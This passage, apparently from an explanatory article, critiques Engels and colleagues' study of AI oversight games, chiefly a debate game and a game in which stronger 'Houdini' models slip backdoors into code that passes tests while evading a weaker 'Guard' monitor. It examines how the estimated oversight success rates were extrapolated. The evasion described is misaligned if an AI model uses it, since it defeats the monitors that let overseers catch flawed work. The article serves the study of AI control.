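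Engels and colleagues also considered nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Every step must succeed, so two steps with an 80% chance each have a 64% chance overall. That is better than a single step with a 60% chance but worse than one with a 70% chance. Their estimates assume the number of steps that gives the best overall result.

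### Debate and hidden backdoors at the same gap

In the debate game, two models (the Houdinis) argued for opposite answers, and the judge (the Guard) won by picking the right one. The questions tested general knowledge, reading comprehension and logic, and none involved code.

In the backdoor game, the Houdini altered a correct solution to a programming problem. It won if the altered program still passed the original tests, gave a wrong output on an input the Houdini named, and was not flagged by the Guard. The Guard read the program and decided by a majority of five votes whether it contained a backdoor. If the Houdini couldn't produce a working backdoor in five attempts, the Guard won.

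| | Debate | Backdoor code |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of successful oversight at a gap of 400 points | 51.7% | 10.0% |
| Guard's rating as general ability rises | Rises | Nearly flat |
| Houdini's rating as general ability rises | Nearly flat | Rises steeply |

A judge who learned nothing from the debaters and tossed a coin would be right 50% of the time, and the estimated success rate for debate is almost the same. Elasky and colleagues correctly cite that rate as the highest of the four games that Engels and colleagues studied, but debate's apparent fivefold advantage in safety means little because the other games don't start from a 50% baseline.

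A better explanation for the difference in slopes is that when both debaters improve, the model defending the truth becomes more persuasive along with its opponent. In the backdoor game, the attacker, Houdini, gets stronger, but the Guard has no critic to help it. The experiment doesn't show whether debate would help a Guard find backdoors, because it changed both the method of oversight and the task.

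The backdoor game also doesn't penalize a Guard for objecting to a sound program, so a Guard that flagged everything would never lose.

### How far the curves can be extended

The models' general ratings ranged from 1,103 to 1,377, so the largest gap Engels and colleagues could test was 274 points. Both estimates at 400 points come from extending the fitted lines. In the backdoor game, even the strongest Houdinis won no more than about half their games against the weakest Guards. The estimated 10% success rate for Guards at 400 points is therefore far below any rate the researchers observed.

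The extension is especially doubtful because the estimate at 400 points assumes that no rating levels off. Stronger Houdinis won more often because they were better at producing backdoors that worked, but their working backdoors were no more likely to escape detection than those of weaker models. Once nearly every attempt produces a working backdoor, a stronger model can gain nothing more in this way, so its rating should level off unless it also gets better at hiding backdoors.

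Later models may well have become better at hiding flaws, which would make oversight harder again. The backdoors in the experiment were often obvious to people, and each sat in a single short program, while a real one could be spread over many files. The Houdinis were also just following a prompt and had not been trained to fool a Guard, whereas OpenAI's sneaky provers had been trained to fool their verifier.
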